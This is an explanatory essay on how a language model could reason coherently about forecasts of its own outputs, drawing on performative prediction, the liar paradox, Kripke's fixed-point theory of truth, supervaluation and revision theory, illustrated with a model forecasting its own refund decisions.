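# How an AI can coherently reason about predictions of its own future outputs

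## How a prediction can reach the output it is about

A self-prediction is a forecast that a system states about its own later output or behaviour. A person makes one by saying "I'll say no if he asks", and a language model makes one when it tells a user how it would respond to some request. Unlike a weather forecast, a self-prediction may reach the process that later produces the outcome and change what it produces. A prediction that influences the outcome it is about is called a performative prediction.

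Economists recognized long before computer scientists that a prediction can change what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. In their modern examples, a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely, and a traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction would still come true.

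### A forecast today, a decision tomorrow

Suppose a company uses a language model to decide on refund requests. Today an employee shows the model a request and asks how likely the model is to approve it tomorrow. The model gives a probability, p. Tomorrow a fresh run of the same model receives the request and approves or rejects it. The forecast is p, which may differ from the model's internal estimate, and the output is tomorrow's decision. The company decides whether tomorrow's run sees p. An employee may paste p into the prompt or keep it in a file that the run can't read.

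Whether a stated forecast is correct then depends on a reaction function, f. For each forecast p that the model might state, f(p) is the probability that tomorrow's run approves once the model has stated p. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses such a function for AI forecasters and defines a fixed point as a forecast for which f(p) = p. A fixed point is still correct after the model has stated it. If f(0.8) = 0.5, the probability of approval is 0.5 once the model has stated 0.8, so that forecast is wrong even if it was sincere.

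How p could get into tomorrow's run depends on how a language model generates text. The model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, converts the scores into probabilities, samples one token, appends it, and repeats until it produces an end marker. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) sets out these steps. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If the choice is between "Approve" at 0.7 and "Reject" at 0.3, halving the temperature squares the odds and raises approval to about 0.84, so the right forecast depends on a setting that may not be available to the forecasting run. *Heads or Tails* (2025) accordingly treats a language model as a probability distribution paired with a sampling function. If that function is deterministic, f takes only the values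 0 and 1. In the standard picture, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) makes precise, the prompt and the text so far determine everything the model retains from one token to the next. A stated p can therefore enter tomorrow's run only as text, unless someone retrains the model overnight.

### Four reactions

Take the locked file first. The forecast is sealed, so f is constant. If the request is one that the run will approve anyway, a yes-or-no forecast fares like this:

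| Forecast | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| approve | approves | yes |
| reject | approves | no |

If the run instead approves such requests with probability 0.7 regardless of the forecast p, then f(p) = 0.7 for every p, and 0.7 is the only correct forecast. Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) mentions two practical ways to keep a forecast hidden until it has come true. The forecaster can seal it in an envelope, or make a cryptographic commitment by sending it in encrypted form and withholding the key.

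A system forecasting itself can still work out a prediction that is sealed in an envelope. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, discuss a scenario of Michael Scriven's in which nobody reveals the prediction, but the predicted system has the same information as the predictor, works out the prediction and then acts against it. Tomorrow's run could easily do this, because it is the same model as today's. Editing the number in the file by hand would not affect tomorrow's output, but changing how the model makes its forecasts would also change how tomorrow's run makes them. A locked file therefore guarantees that f is constant, but not that the model can produce the correct forecast.

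Now let the run read the forecast and do whatever it finds there:

| Forecast | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| approve | approves | yes |
| reject | rejects | yes |

Rummens and Cuypers call the mechanism in this conforming run "fatalist" and write the condition for a correct forecast as P = P, which every P satisfies. The merits of the refund request no longer affect the answer, and accuracy gives the model no reason to prefer one answer to the other. Ismael (2019) sees this as an advantage in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, because a forecaster that cannot be wrong is free to choose the answer whose consequences it prefers. Ismael considers an ordinary decision to be a self-fulfilling prediction of this kind.

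The contrary run reads the forecast and does the opposite:

| Forecast | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| approve | rejects | no |
| reject | approves | no |

The condition is now P = not-P, and no yes-or-no forecast satisfies it. A few lines of code could produce such a run. Ismael's version is a box with two lights that flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green when the prediction is "red". More knowledge does not help the forecaster. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that a predictor which finds no solution falls back on a default, here "reject". Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that tomorrow's run will approve. The model can hold this correct belief but cannot state it, because stating it would make it false. An outside observer who keeps quiet can still forecast the output correctly.

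Real reactions are probably weaker than either of these. Suppose that the run leans towards the forecast, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p:

| Forecast p | f(p) | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 too low |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 too low |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | none |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 too high |

Only 0.6 survives being stated. If the run would approve with probability 0.5 when it reads no forecast, then 0.5 is correct in the locked file and wrong in the prompt. (Some such fixed point exists whenever f is continuous, as Grunberg, Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in 1954.)

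### Why the model cannot simply run itself

If the forecast is sealed and the run ignores forecasting, we can predict what tomorrow's run will do by giving the request to a copy of the model a hundred times today and counting the approvals. This fails when the run reads the forecast, p, because the copy then needs p in its prompt, and p is what we are trying to find. To obtain p, the copy would have to make a forecast too, by running another copy that would have to do the same, and no copy would ever reach the decision. *Undecidability everywhere?* describes the same regress, in which predicting oneself completely requires predicting oneself predicting oneself, and so on. Karl Popper named it after Tristram Shandy, the narrator who writes down his life more slowly than he lives it.

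Even without the regress, a full simulation takes too much computation to serve as a general method. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives a proof for programs that must answer yes or no within a time limit. Suppose that some method could predict, within the limit, what any such program will answer to any problem. A new program could then apply the method to itself and return the opposite answer. This program also finishes within the limit, so the method ought to cover it, but its answer contradicts the method's prediction. Hence any fully general method must sometimes take longer than the program it predicts. The result doesn't rule out methods that work for particular programs, such as one that approves every request, which is trivial to predict.

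Ismael thinks this emphasis is misplaced, because a system could take a simulation's result as a new input and act against it, however fast the simulation runs. That seems right for runs in which the system does act against the forecast, and a theorem in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) supports it. Given any deterministic predictor with a declared time limit, the construction produces an experiment that runs the predictor to completion on the experiment's own description and then outputs the opposite of the first predicted bit. A longer time limit only changes how long the experiment takes. Lloyd's point about the computation required still holds when nothing acts against the forecast.

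A model that knows its own f can avoid the regress, because f summarizes its behavior and replaces the nested copies. In the leaning case, the model solves p = 0.3 + 0.5p and gets 0.6. It could also estimate f by putting different values of p into the prompts of copies and counting approvals. This avoids the regress too, because the copies read a number instead of making a forecast. Within a single answer, however, a language model cannot execute itself to see what it would output and must rely on an internal estimate, as Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) point out in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*. In their example, a user named Annie asks what the model would reply to "Hi, my name is Eliza". The model might misunderstand the question and ask Annie whether she wants to change her name, or it might understand the question and still predict its reply wrongly.

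### Evidence about oneself, or an intervention

Whether a model should become more confident that it will approve after stating "I will approve" depends on where the statement came from. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. The model then has to choose without that knowledge, so it picks at random, say box 1. If it treats its own choice as evidence, as it would the expert's, it wrongly infers that the prize must be in box 1 and expects to win with probability 1. If it correctly treats the choice as an intervention, an act from outside that carries no information about what came before it, the probability stays at 1/2.

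The error can compound. In a longer version with five slot machines, one simulated player that treated its own past choices as evidence picked machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, even though machine 1 was the best.

Refund forecasts work the same way. Suppose a model is equally likely to be lenient, approving 90% of refund requests, or strict, approving 20%. Suppose also that it learned to forecast from texts by people who knew which kind they were and spoke accordingly. Without access to its own disposition, it happens to sample "I will approve". If we treat that sentence as evidence of its disposition, we conclude that the model is lenient and that the probability of approval is 0.9. If we treat it as an intervention, the two dispositions remain equally likely and the probability of approval is 0.55. Both figures assume a sealed forecast. If the sentence did draw on the model's actual disposition,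 0.9 would be correct, so the right figure depends on whether models have that kind of access to themselves.

The reaction function f is defined in terms of an intervention, so f(p) is what happens if the model states p, whatever led it to do so. Company records of past forecasts and decisions are not enough to determine f. Sealed forecasts may match the decisions almost perfectly because the same model produced both, even if f(p) is the same for every p.

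Language models are prone to mistake their own guesses for something the user told them because, as Ortega and colleagues note, a standard sequence model handles its own earlier words and the user's words as the same kind of symbol. They expect the damage to be small when the rest of the conversation is informative and large when it is ambiguous. To prevent this, they propose training in which the model acts first and an expert then reveals what the expert would have done.

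### The liar and the truth-teller

The contrary run resembles a much older problem in logic, the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". If the sentence is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true, so neither value fits. The truth-teller, "this sentence is true", has the reverse problem, because either value fits and nothing settles which is correct. The tables for the contrary and conforming runs describe the liar and the truth-teller respectively, once truth values replace forecasts.

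Ismael brings the prediction puzzle even closer to the liar paradox with a machine that displays its answers. The machine cannot correctly answer "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?", and if "yes" replaces "no" in the question, it cannot answer wrongly. The refund case differs from these questions in that it involves a time lag and a causal link, whereas the liar's link is purely logical. People who disagree about what the prediction puzzle means for determinism still accept the parallel. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, holds that the puzzle shows only that nobody can predict an action while acting to disprove the prediction. Dzhafarov, in a review of that paper, rejects its main thesis but agrees that, as far as the prediction goes, a forecaster able to contravene its own forecast faces a variant of the liar. An important difference is that the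 contrary run produces a definite output tomorrow, and only the forecast fails, whereas the liar sentence has no later event to give it a truth value.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995), the liar has no consistent assignment of truth values and the truth-teller has exactly two. The entry also describes a harmless circular case. Let sentence A be "B is true or C is true", let B be "A is true", and let C be "A is not true". Either B or C holds whether or not A is true, so A must be true, which makes B true and C not true. This is the only consistent assignment. A run that reads the forecast and approves whatever it says is harmless in the same way. A ban on self-reference would exclude these cases along with the liar. Theories of truth provide ways to distinguish them from the liar, and also include proposals for handling a claim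 that has no consistent assignment.

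## Following references until a self-report is settled: Kripke's fixed points

A self-report is a claim that a system makes about itself. It may concern the system's behavior ("tomorrow's run will approve request 17") or the truth of another self-report ("my last forecast was wrong"). To reason about such claims, the system needs a notion of truth that applies to them. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that classical logic cannot supply one in general.

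### Tarski's theorem and his hierarchy

Tarski required any definition of truth to imply, for every sentence, a statement of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." Suppose a language can describe its own sentences in enough detail to form a liar sentence L, equivalent to "L is not true". By Tarski's schema, L is true if and only if L is not true. Classical logic requires L to be one or the other, so it is both, and a contradiction implies every sentence. A consistent classical language that can describe its sentences in this much detail therefore cannot contain its own truth predicate, an expression that applies to exactly its true sentences. Some less expressive languages can contain one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on revision theory describes small classical languages that refer to their own sentences and contain a truth predicate, which is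 possible because they have no liar sentence.

Tarski's remedy was a hierarchy of languages. The lowest language has no word for "true". The next has a word for truth in the lowest, the one above that has a word for truth in both, and so on. In the refund example, "tomorrow's run will approve" would be at level 0, "that forecast is true" at level 1, and a claim about the truth of that second sentence at level 2. The model could only describe a report as true or false from a higher level, so it could never produce a liar sentence.

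Many harmless reports would also be ruled out. *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke, 1975) takes an example from the Watergate affair. John Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's assertion, so each assertion would have to be at a higher level than the other. Yet the facts can easily settle whether each is true. If Dean has made one other true statement about Watergate, Nixon's assertion is false, and if everything else Nixon said about it was also false, Dean's is true. Two runs of a model that audit each other's logs would have the same problem. Each would also have to pick a level before knowing what the other's log contains.

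Filtering sentences by their wording would not reliably prevent paradox either. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Normally we could check this by counting the true and false ones. But suppose Nixon's assertions are evenly split between true and false, except for one more, "everything Jones says about Watergate is true". If Jones has said nothing else about Watergate, his remark is true if and only if it is false. Kripke concludes that nothing in the form or meaning of a sentence guarantees that it is free of paradox. A model's statement that "most of the forecasts in that log are wrong" could become paradoxical in the same way if one of those forecasts is about the statement itself.

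### The procedure

Kripke keeps a single word "true" and lets some claims go without a truth value. For a finite set of claims, the construction is a short algorithm:

1. Mark every claim "unknown".
2. Evaluate all the claims at once, using the previous round's marks for any claims they mention.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round changes nothing.

The claim "B is true" takes B's mark, and "B is false" takes the opposite mark, or "unknown" if B is unknown. Compound claims follow the strong Kleene rules, which Kripke borrowed from the logician Stephen Kleene:

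| X | Y | not X | X and Y | X or Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| true | unknown | false | unknown | true |
| false | false | true | false | false |
| false | unknown | true | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

(Swapping X and Y doesn't change the last two columns.) A compound sentence gets a truth value as soon as its known parts are enough to determine one, so "snow is white or L" is true even though L never gets a value. Kripke insists that "unknown" means a sentence has no truth value, rather than a third one.

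The procedure must stop because the rules are monotone, meaning that replacing an "unknown" in the table with "true" or "false" never changes a result that was already true or false. Every claim starts as unknown, so round 1 can only add values. Round 2 then works from the same marks as round 1 or from more of them, so it keeps every value that round 1 assigned, and the same holds for each later round. Each claim therefore changes at most once, and n claims need at most n rounds that change anything. For languages with infinitely many sentences, Kripke pools the results of all the finite rounds and continues from there until the process can settle no more sentences.

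The final marks are a fixed point, since re-evaluation leaves them unchanged. They are also the least fixed point. The starting marks contain nothing that could disagree with any other fixed point. By monotonicity, evaluating both cannot create a disagreement, and evaluation leaves the other fixed point unchanged, so the marks after one round still agree with it. The same argument applies to every later round, so whatever the procedure settles has the same value in every fixed point.

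Kripke calls a claim grounded if it has a truth value in the least fixed point. The round in which the claim gets that value serves as its level in Tarski's sense, but this level depends on the facts and nobody has to choose it in advance.

### Two sets of reports worked by hand

Suppose that tomorrow's run will approve request 17 and that the forecast is sealed. Today's model reports:

- P: "Tomorrow's run will approve request 17."
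- Q: "P is true or R is true."
- R: "P is false and Q is true."

| Round | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 1 | true | unknown | unknown |
| 2 | true | true | false |

In round 1 only P gets a value, because it depends on no other report. In round 2 the truth of P makes Q true and R false, whatever the unknown parts turn out to be. A third round changes nothing. Tarski's hierarchy would exclude Q, R or both because they refer to each other, but this procedure gives both a value.

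The next set comes from Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*:

- A: "B is true."
- B: "C is false."
- C: "A is false and B is true."

Here A depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on A and B, so every evaluation starts from unknowns and returns "unknown". Round 1 is therefore the same as round 0, and the procedure stops with nothing settled. The same happens in any circular set with no outside fact to start from, because in the strong Kleene table unknown inputs give only unknown outputs.

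Yet checking two cases is enough to solve the set. If B is true, then A is true, so C is false, as B requires. If B is false, then C is false, because C asserts that B is true. But if C is false, then B is true, which is a contradiction. Only the first case is consistent, so A and B are true and C is false.

### Why a claim can stay unknown

Claims can stay unknown for different reasons:

| Outcome | Example | Result of the procedure | Consistent assignments |
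|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P, Q, R | all settled | one |
| Paradoxical | "This claim is not true" | unknown | none |
| Arbitrary | "This claim is true" | unknown | two |
| Determinate but out of reach | A, B, C | unknown | one |

Kripke distinguishes the ungrounded cases using larger fixed points. If the procedure starts with the truth-teller ("this claim is true") marked true instead of unknown, re-evaluation preserves the mark, and the process ends in a fixed point where the truth-teller is true. Starting with it marked false works equally well. The liar has no truth value in any fixed point, which is Kripke's definition of a paradoxical claim. Because a fixed point can leave some claims without a value, one liar in a log of self-reports doesn't stop the others from receiving values. If every claim in the log had to be true or false, no consistent assignment would exist.

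Some fixed points involve arbitrary choices, such as making the truth-teller true. Kripke calls a fixed point intrinsic if no other fixed point reverses any truth value it assigns, and he shows that there is a largest intrinsic fixed point. It makes true, for example, the claim "either this claim or its negation is true", which is ungrounded but is true in some fixed points and false in none.

A claim can have only one possible value and still be left out of the largest intrinsic fixed point. Walsh (2024), in *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth*, illustrates this with the claim "the truth-teller is true or it is not". Under the strong Kleene rules, this claim is true in some fixed points and false in none, but it is left out because it becomes true only once somebody has chosen a value for the truth-teller.

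### Filling the gaps in every possible way

That last result looks odd, since any choice would make the claim true. The same happens to a forecaster facing the contrary run, which does the opposite of whatever it reads. If "this forecast is right" is unknown, the strong Kleene rules also mark "Either this forecast is right or it is not" unknown, even though that sentence seems safe to assert.

Kripke offers Bas van Fraassen's method of supervaluation as an alternative that can settle sentences such as "Either this forecast is right or it is not". In each round, we consider every way of replacing the unknowns with "true" or "false". A claim that has the same value under every replacement gets that value, and the rest stay unknown. The example is true whether the forecast is right or not, so it is settled in the first round. Settling more claims only leaves fewer replacements to consider, so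 the method is still monotone and a least fixed point exists here too.

The choice between strong Kleene evaluation and supervaluation can matter for a forecast that the run will read. Suppose the run's code has one branch that approves on reading "approve" and another that approves on reading "reject". Let P be "the run will approve". The condition for a correct forecast is then P = (P or not P). Strong Kleene evaluation leaves P unknown, although the run approves either way. Supervaluation makes P true.

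Supervaluation has its own drawbacks. With n unknown claims, there are 2ⁿ replacements to consider. Supervaluation can also make an "or" claim true when neither half is, so a model could assert that its forecast is right or not right without being able to assert either. Dopico, Nicolai and Stern (2025) explain in *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* that, in the language of arithmetic, the supervaluational fixed points are so complex to define that no axioms can pick out exactly those interpretations of "true", whereas axioms can do this for the strong Kleene fixed points. A, B and C also stay unknown under supervaluation, because each comes out true under some replacements and false under others. Kripke declined to recommend either scheme over the other.

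### Asserting only what is grounded

Kripke motivates the construction with an imaginary learner who is told to call a sentence true exactly when entitled to assert that sentence. The learner starts with sentences like "snow is white", then evaluates sentences about their truth, and never reaches the liar or the truth-teller. A model could similarly assert a self-report only if it is grounded, and otherwise withhold it. It would then state a sealed forecast once the facts settle it. It would withhold a yes-or-no forecast that the contrary run will read, as well as one that the conforming run will read, for which either answer would come true. This policy never requires an arbitrary choice, and the rounds are quick to compute for a finite set of reports.

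One objection is that the model cannot explain why it is withholding a report. The procedure never makes L true, so from outside we can say that L is not true. The model has to withhold that statement, because it is L itself, and making L true would bring back the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) describes this inability to state their own solution accurately as a central problem for theories of this type. Kripke conceded the point, writing that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

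Suppose we add a word for "unsettled", so that "X is unsettled" is true when X is unknown and false otherwise. Settling X can now turn a true claim into a false one, so the rules are no longer monotone and the rounds need not end. Take the claim U, "U is false or U is unsettled". It starts as unknown, which makes it true in round 1. That makes it false in round 2, true again in round 3, and so on without end. Logicians call this revenge, because the notion meant to resolve the paradox produces a new one.

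*Generalized Revenge* (Murzi and Rossi 2019) extends the objection to a broad class of theories that weaken classical logic but recover it for well-behaved sentences. If such a theory also obeys natural-looking rules for the words "paradoxical" and "unparadoxical", every sentence follows from it. Lucas Rosenblatt disputed that the rules are natural. *Revenge* (Murzi 2021) replies that Rosenblatt's alternative splits paradoxicality into fragments, much as Tarski's hierarchy splits truth. *Dissolving the paradoxicality paradox* (Nava) argues that, for theories based on strong Kleene logic, no reading of "paradoxical" supports both required rules without restriction.

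### Saying that a report is unsettled

One way to say that L is not true is to finish the procedure, then count every unknown claim as not true, which Kripke calls closing off the truth predicate. "L is not true" is then true, but since L is that sentence, the model would assert L while denying that L is true. Tarski's schema still holds for every claim that already had a value, but it fails for L. Čulina, in *How to Conquer the Liar*, accepts this result and treats the closed-off language as a second valuation, which can express that the first valuation failed. Kripke was more cautious, because the closed-off language is classical and so, by Tarski's theorem, still cannot express its own truth.

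Gaifman (1992), in *Pointers to Truth*, instead considers who is speaking. Jack says that what he is saying now is nonsense, and Jill agrees. Jack's remark is nonsense, but Jill's is correct, even though she is only agreeing with him. If truth belongs to particular utterances, a later report can correctly describe an earlier one as unsettled. This suits a language model, which produces its reports in sequence. To avoid having a report describe its own status, a separate program could also run Kripke's procedure and label the report "unsettled".

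Hartry Field adds an operator, "determinately", to say that the liar is not determinately true. A new liar, "this sentence is not determinately true", then requires a stronger operator, and Field supplies infinitely many of them. Scott Soames and Terence Parsons see no need for new vocabulary. They hold that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact, which the word "true" does not need to express.

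The revenge problem seems less serious for the policy than for the theory. A theory of truth meant to cover all of language should be able to describe its own verdicts. A policy about when to speak only has to distinguish withholding a claim from asserting its negation, and a model can stay silent about L without asserting "L is not true". The silence could still influence tomorrow's run, which may react to finding no forecast.

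### When withholding loses an answer

The case of A, B and C is a stronger objection to the policy of asserting only grounded reports. Checking two cases shows that A and B are true and C is false, but a model that follows the policy has to withhold all three. Calling the set contradictory would be worse, and Bae found that language models often make this mistake.

Kripke's larger fixed points can recover the answer. Under the strong Kleene rules, this set has exactly two fixed points: one leaves everything unknown, and the other makes A and B true and C false. No sentence is true in one and false in the other, so the largest intrinsic fixed point includes the second. A model could therefore assert whatever has a value in the largest intrinsic fixed point. It would then give the answer here and still withhold judgment on the liar and the truth-teller. Čulina defends this fixed point as the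 right model of truth, for reasons unrelated to language models.

The drawback is that the model must search for solutions, since propagation from unknowns never reaches them. It must also check that no other fixed point conflicts with what it finds. The number of true-or-false assignments grows from eight for three reports to about a trillion for forty, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. The model could use less computation by guessing a value for every report and re-evaluating repeatedly, as revision theory does. But it would then lose the guarantee that each stage improves on the one before, which Rivello, in *Revision without revision sequences*, regards as characteristic of Kripke-style theories.

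## Re-evaluating a self-report from every starting guess: revision theory

Revision theory starts with a guessed value, true or false, for every claim and then repeatedly re-evaluates them all. Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger developed it independently and published it in 1982, and Gupta and Nuel Belnap gave it its standard form in a 1993 book. Unlike Kripke's procedure, which starts with every claim unknown and leaves some that way, revision theory makes every claim true or false at every stage, though some claims never settle on one value.

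### A circular definition as a rule for revising guesses

Suppose a company has a policy for marking two of its model's reports, a and b, as suspect:

- Report a is suspect if a or b is suspect.
- Report b is suspect if neither report is suspect.

The policy defines "suspect" in terms of itself, so we can't use it directly to determine which reports are suspect, but we can apply it to any guess. If we guess that neither report is suspect, the policy makes b suspect and a not. Applying it to that result makes a suspect and b not, and applying it again changes nothing. The other three guesses either start at this result or reach it in one step, so a is suspect and b is not, whatever we guess. In *Finite Circular Definitions*, Gupta gives a definition with this structure and points out that Kripke's procedure doesn't settle it, even with supervaluation.

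Gupta and Belnap think that truth is a circular concept of this kind. They read each instance of Tarski's schema ("'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white") as part of a definition of "true". The definition gives us a way to revise guesses about which claims are true:

1. Mark every claim true or false.
2. Evaluate all the claims by classical logic, assuming that the marks are correct for any claims they mention.
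3. Use the results as the new marks and return to step 2.

Step 2 is called the revision rule, and the series of guesses it produces is called a revision sequence. A claim is stable in a sequence if it keeps the same value from some stage onwards. Gupta and Belnap call a claim categorically true if it is stably true in every revision sequence, whatever the starting guess.

The liar and the truth-teller behave like this:

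| Stage | Liar, guessed true | Liar, guessed false | Truth-teller, guessed true | Truth-teller, guessed false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | true | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | false |

The liar sentence flips between true and false forever, but this produces no contradiction, because no single guess makes it both. Gupta describes a proof system that makes this explicit. Each line of a proof carries a stage number, and applying a definition changes that number by one. From "the liar is not true" at stage 3 we can infer "the liar is true" at stage 4, and the two lines don't conflict because they belong to different stages.

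The truth-teller keeps whatever value it started with, so it is neither categorically true nor categorically false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this is different from having no truth value. Gupta and Belnap see an advantage here over Kripke's theory, which allows several fixed points that differ on the truth-teller. The facts alone then don't determine what "true" applies to unless we give one fixed point a special status. In revision theory, the facts do determine the revision rule, which Gupta and Belnap take to be the meaning of "true". Aladdin Yaqūb, another revision theorist, objects that a revision process needs a starting guess before it can make anything true, and that the facts don't supply one.

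### All eight starts for A, B and C

In the example that Kripke's procedure left unknown, A is "B is true", B is "C is false", and C is "A is false and B is true". There are eight possible starting guesses:

| Starting guess (A, B, C) | After one revision | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| true, true, false | true, true, false | never changes |
| false, true, false | true, true, true | in the cycle |
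| true, true, true | true, false, false | in the cycle |
| true, false, false | false, true, false | in the cycle |
| false, false, false | false, true, false | joins the cycle after 1 revision |
| false, false, true | false, false, false | joins the cycle after 2 revisions |
| true, false, true | false, false, false | joins the cycle after 2 revisions |
| false, true, true | true, false, true | joins the cycle after 3 revisions |

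Seven of the eight starting guesses end in the same three-step cycle. Each guess in the cycle is wrong about exactly one claim, first A, then C, then B, so every revision corrects one mistake and makes another.

None of the three claims is categorically true or false, since each keeps changing in the cycle. Revision leaves a guess unchanged exactly when the guess is consistent. It therefore keeps the consistent assignment if that is the starting guess, but never reaches it from any other.

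### What each theory settles

Revision settles every claim that Kripke's procedure settles. Suppose the procedure finds a claim's value in round 3. That value doesn't depend on any claim that was still unknown. By monotonicity, replacing the unknowns with guesses can't change it, so three revisions produce the same value from any starting guess.

Revision theory also settles some claims that Kripke's procedure leaves unknown. "Either this forecast is right or it is not" is ungrounded under strong Kleene evaluation if the forecast has no truth value. In revision theory, every guess makes one half of the sentence true, so the whole sentence is true after one revision and stays true, whatever the starting guess. This holds even if the forecast keeps flipping between true and false, as the liar sentence does.

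Supervaluation would settle that sentence too, but not the following set, which adapts an example known as Gupta's puzzle. Two runs of a model comment on a supervisor's report. Run 1 reports that the supervisor's report is true, and run 2 reports that it is false. The supervisor's report is "At most one of those two runs is right." The runs contradict each other, so the supervisor must be right, which makes run 1 right and run 2 wrong. Kripke's procedure can't reach this conclusion. Even with supervaluation, one of the ways of filling in the unknowns makes both runs right, and the supervisor's report would then be false. Revision gets the answer from any start:

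- After one revision, exactly one of the runs is right.
- After two, the supervisor is right.
- After three, run 1 is right and run 2 is wrong, and nothing changes afterwards.

The A, B, C example favours Kripke's theory, provided we use its larger fixed points. The largest intrinsic fixed point contains the one consistent assignment, whereas revision gives no categorical verdict on it. But that fixed point leaves "either this forecast is right or it is not" unknown when the forecast is a liar or a truth-teller, while revision makes the sentence true.

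### Continuing past the finite stages

A set of n claims has only 2ⁿ possible guesses, so every revision sequence must eventually repeat itself. This isn't guaranteed with infinitely many claims, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Claim 0 is a logical truth, claim 1 is "claim 0 is true", claim 2 is "claim 1 is true", and so on. One further claim is that all of these are true. If we start by guessing that everything is false, the numbered claims become true one after another. At every finite stage some of them are still false, so the further claim is false too, although intuitively it should be true.

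Revision theorists therefore extend the sequence with a limit stage, which comes after all the finite stages. Ordinary revision resumes from there, and more limit stages follow. In the example, all the numbered claims are true at the first limit stage, and the next revision makes the further claim true.

No stage comes immediately before a limit stage, so the revision rule can't produce the guess there. All the main proposals carry over the value of any claim that has become stable. They disagree about claims that are still changing, such as the liar:

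| Proposal | Value of an unstable claim at a limit stage |
|---|---|
| Herzberger (1982) | false |
| Gupta (1982) | its value in the starting guess |
| Gupta and Belnap (1993) | either value, and a categorical verdict must hold for every choice |
| Yaqūb (1993) | depends on the values given at other limit stages |

Yaqūb's rule is meant to remove accidental patterns. If two liar sentences start with the same truth value and get the same value at every limit stage, they always flip together, and "these two claims have the same truth value" becomes stably true in that sequence. Yaqūb regards this as an artefact of the method, because the two sentences are unrelated.

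Campbell-Moore (2019), in *Limits in the Revision Theory*, proposes that a limit stage should preserve more than the values of individual claims. After any ordinary revision, exactly one of the liar and its negation is true. Both are unstable, however, so Gupta and Belnap's rule allows a limit stage to make both true. In the strictest version of Campbell-Moore's proposal, a limit stage must keep any property that the earlier guesses have settled into, provided that guesses with the property can't come arbitrarily close to one without it. The true sentences at a limit stage then always form a consistent set that contains either each sentence or its negation. (Campbell-Moore's main reason for the change is that the usual rule is too weak for numerical concepts such as probability.)

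A poor choice at a limit stage can also disturb other claims for a few stages afterwards. Gupta and Belnap therefore define a second notion, near stability, which allows a claim to fluctuate for finitely many stages after each limit. Near stability guarantees that "not X" is true exactly when X is not true, which ordinary stability does not. But the resulting theory implies, for some property, that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for every number, and also that some number lacks it. Gupta and Belnap don't choose between the two notions.

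### Objections and replies

The variety of limit rules is an objection to revision theory. Benedikt Löwe, quoted by Rivello, asks of a theory of something as central as truth, "shouldn't it provide answers that do not depend on such minor details?" Gupta and Belnap respond by accepting a verdict only if it holds for every permitted choice. But they still have to decide which choices to permit, and whether to use stability or near stability.

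Critics also object to the theory's complexity. Vann McGee pointed out that the set of stably true sentences in the language of arithmetic is so complicated that even an ideal reasoner could not recognise its members. This reasoner would know every fact that doesn't involve truth and could produce flawless proofs of any finite length. Löwe and Philip Welch found that the standard axioms of set theory leave some questions about such sets unanswered. It is hard to believe our ordinary notion of truth is so complex.

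Neither objection matters much for a model's finite log of reports, at least if the reports refer only to one another and to settled facts. Gupta studies definitions for which the revision process is complete after finitely many stages. No algorithm can tell in general whether a definition is of this kind, but the definitions in such a log always are. After those stages, only guesses that recur in a cycle remain, and a claim counts as true if it is true in all of them. The process needs no limit stages, and the proof system with numbered stages can prove exactly the claims that count as true.

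Another objection concerns Gupta's description of revision as a way to improve a guess. It seems more accurate to say that revision tests a guess and sometimes also leads to a better one. In the A, B, C example, a guess with one mistake never gets better. Gupta conceded something similar about limit stages, writing that the "seeming improvements" collected there may later prove illusory.

Finally, the theory gives no verdict on the liar. Its defenders reply that it aims only to describe how we reason about the liar, and that evaluation does refute whatever value we give it. They also argue that three-valued theories avoid the problem only by restricting the language, because a "not" that also covers unsettled claims would bring back the revenge problem. This seems a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of what "true" means. The theory is less help to a model that has to answer a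 question, because it diagnoses the liar but leaves the model to decide what to output.

Rivello tries to keep the advantages of both theories. The method starts with every claim unknown, as Kripke's does, and considers every way of filling in the unknowns, as supervaluation does. It then revises each guess indefinitely, whereas supervaluation evaluates it only once. If a claim stabilises at the same value from every guess, the method fixes that value. It then repeats the process with the remaining claims.

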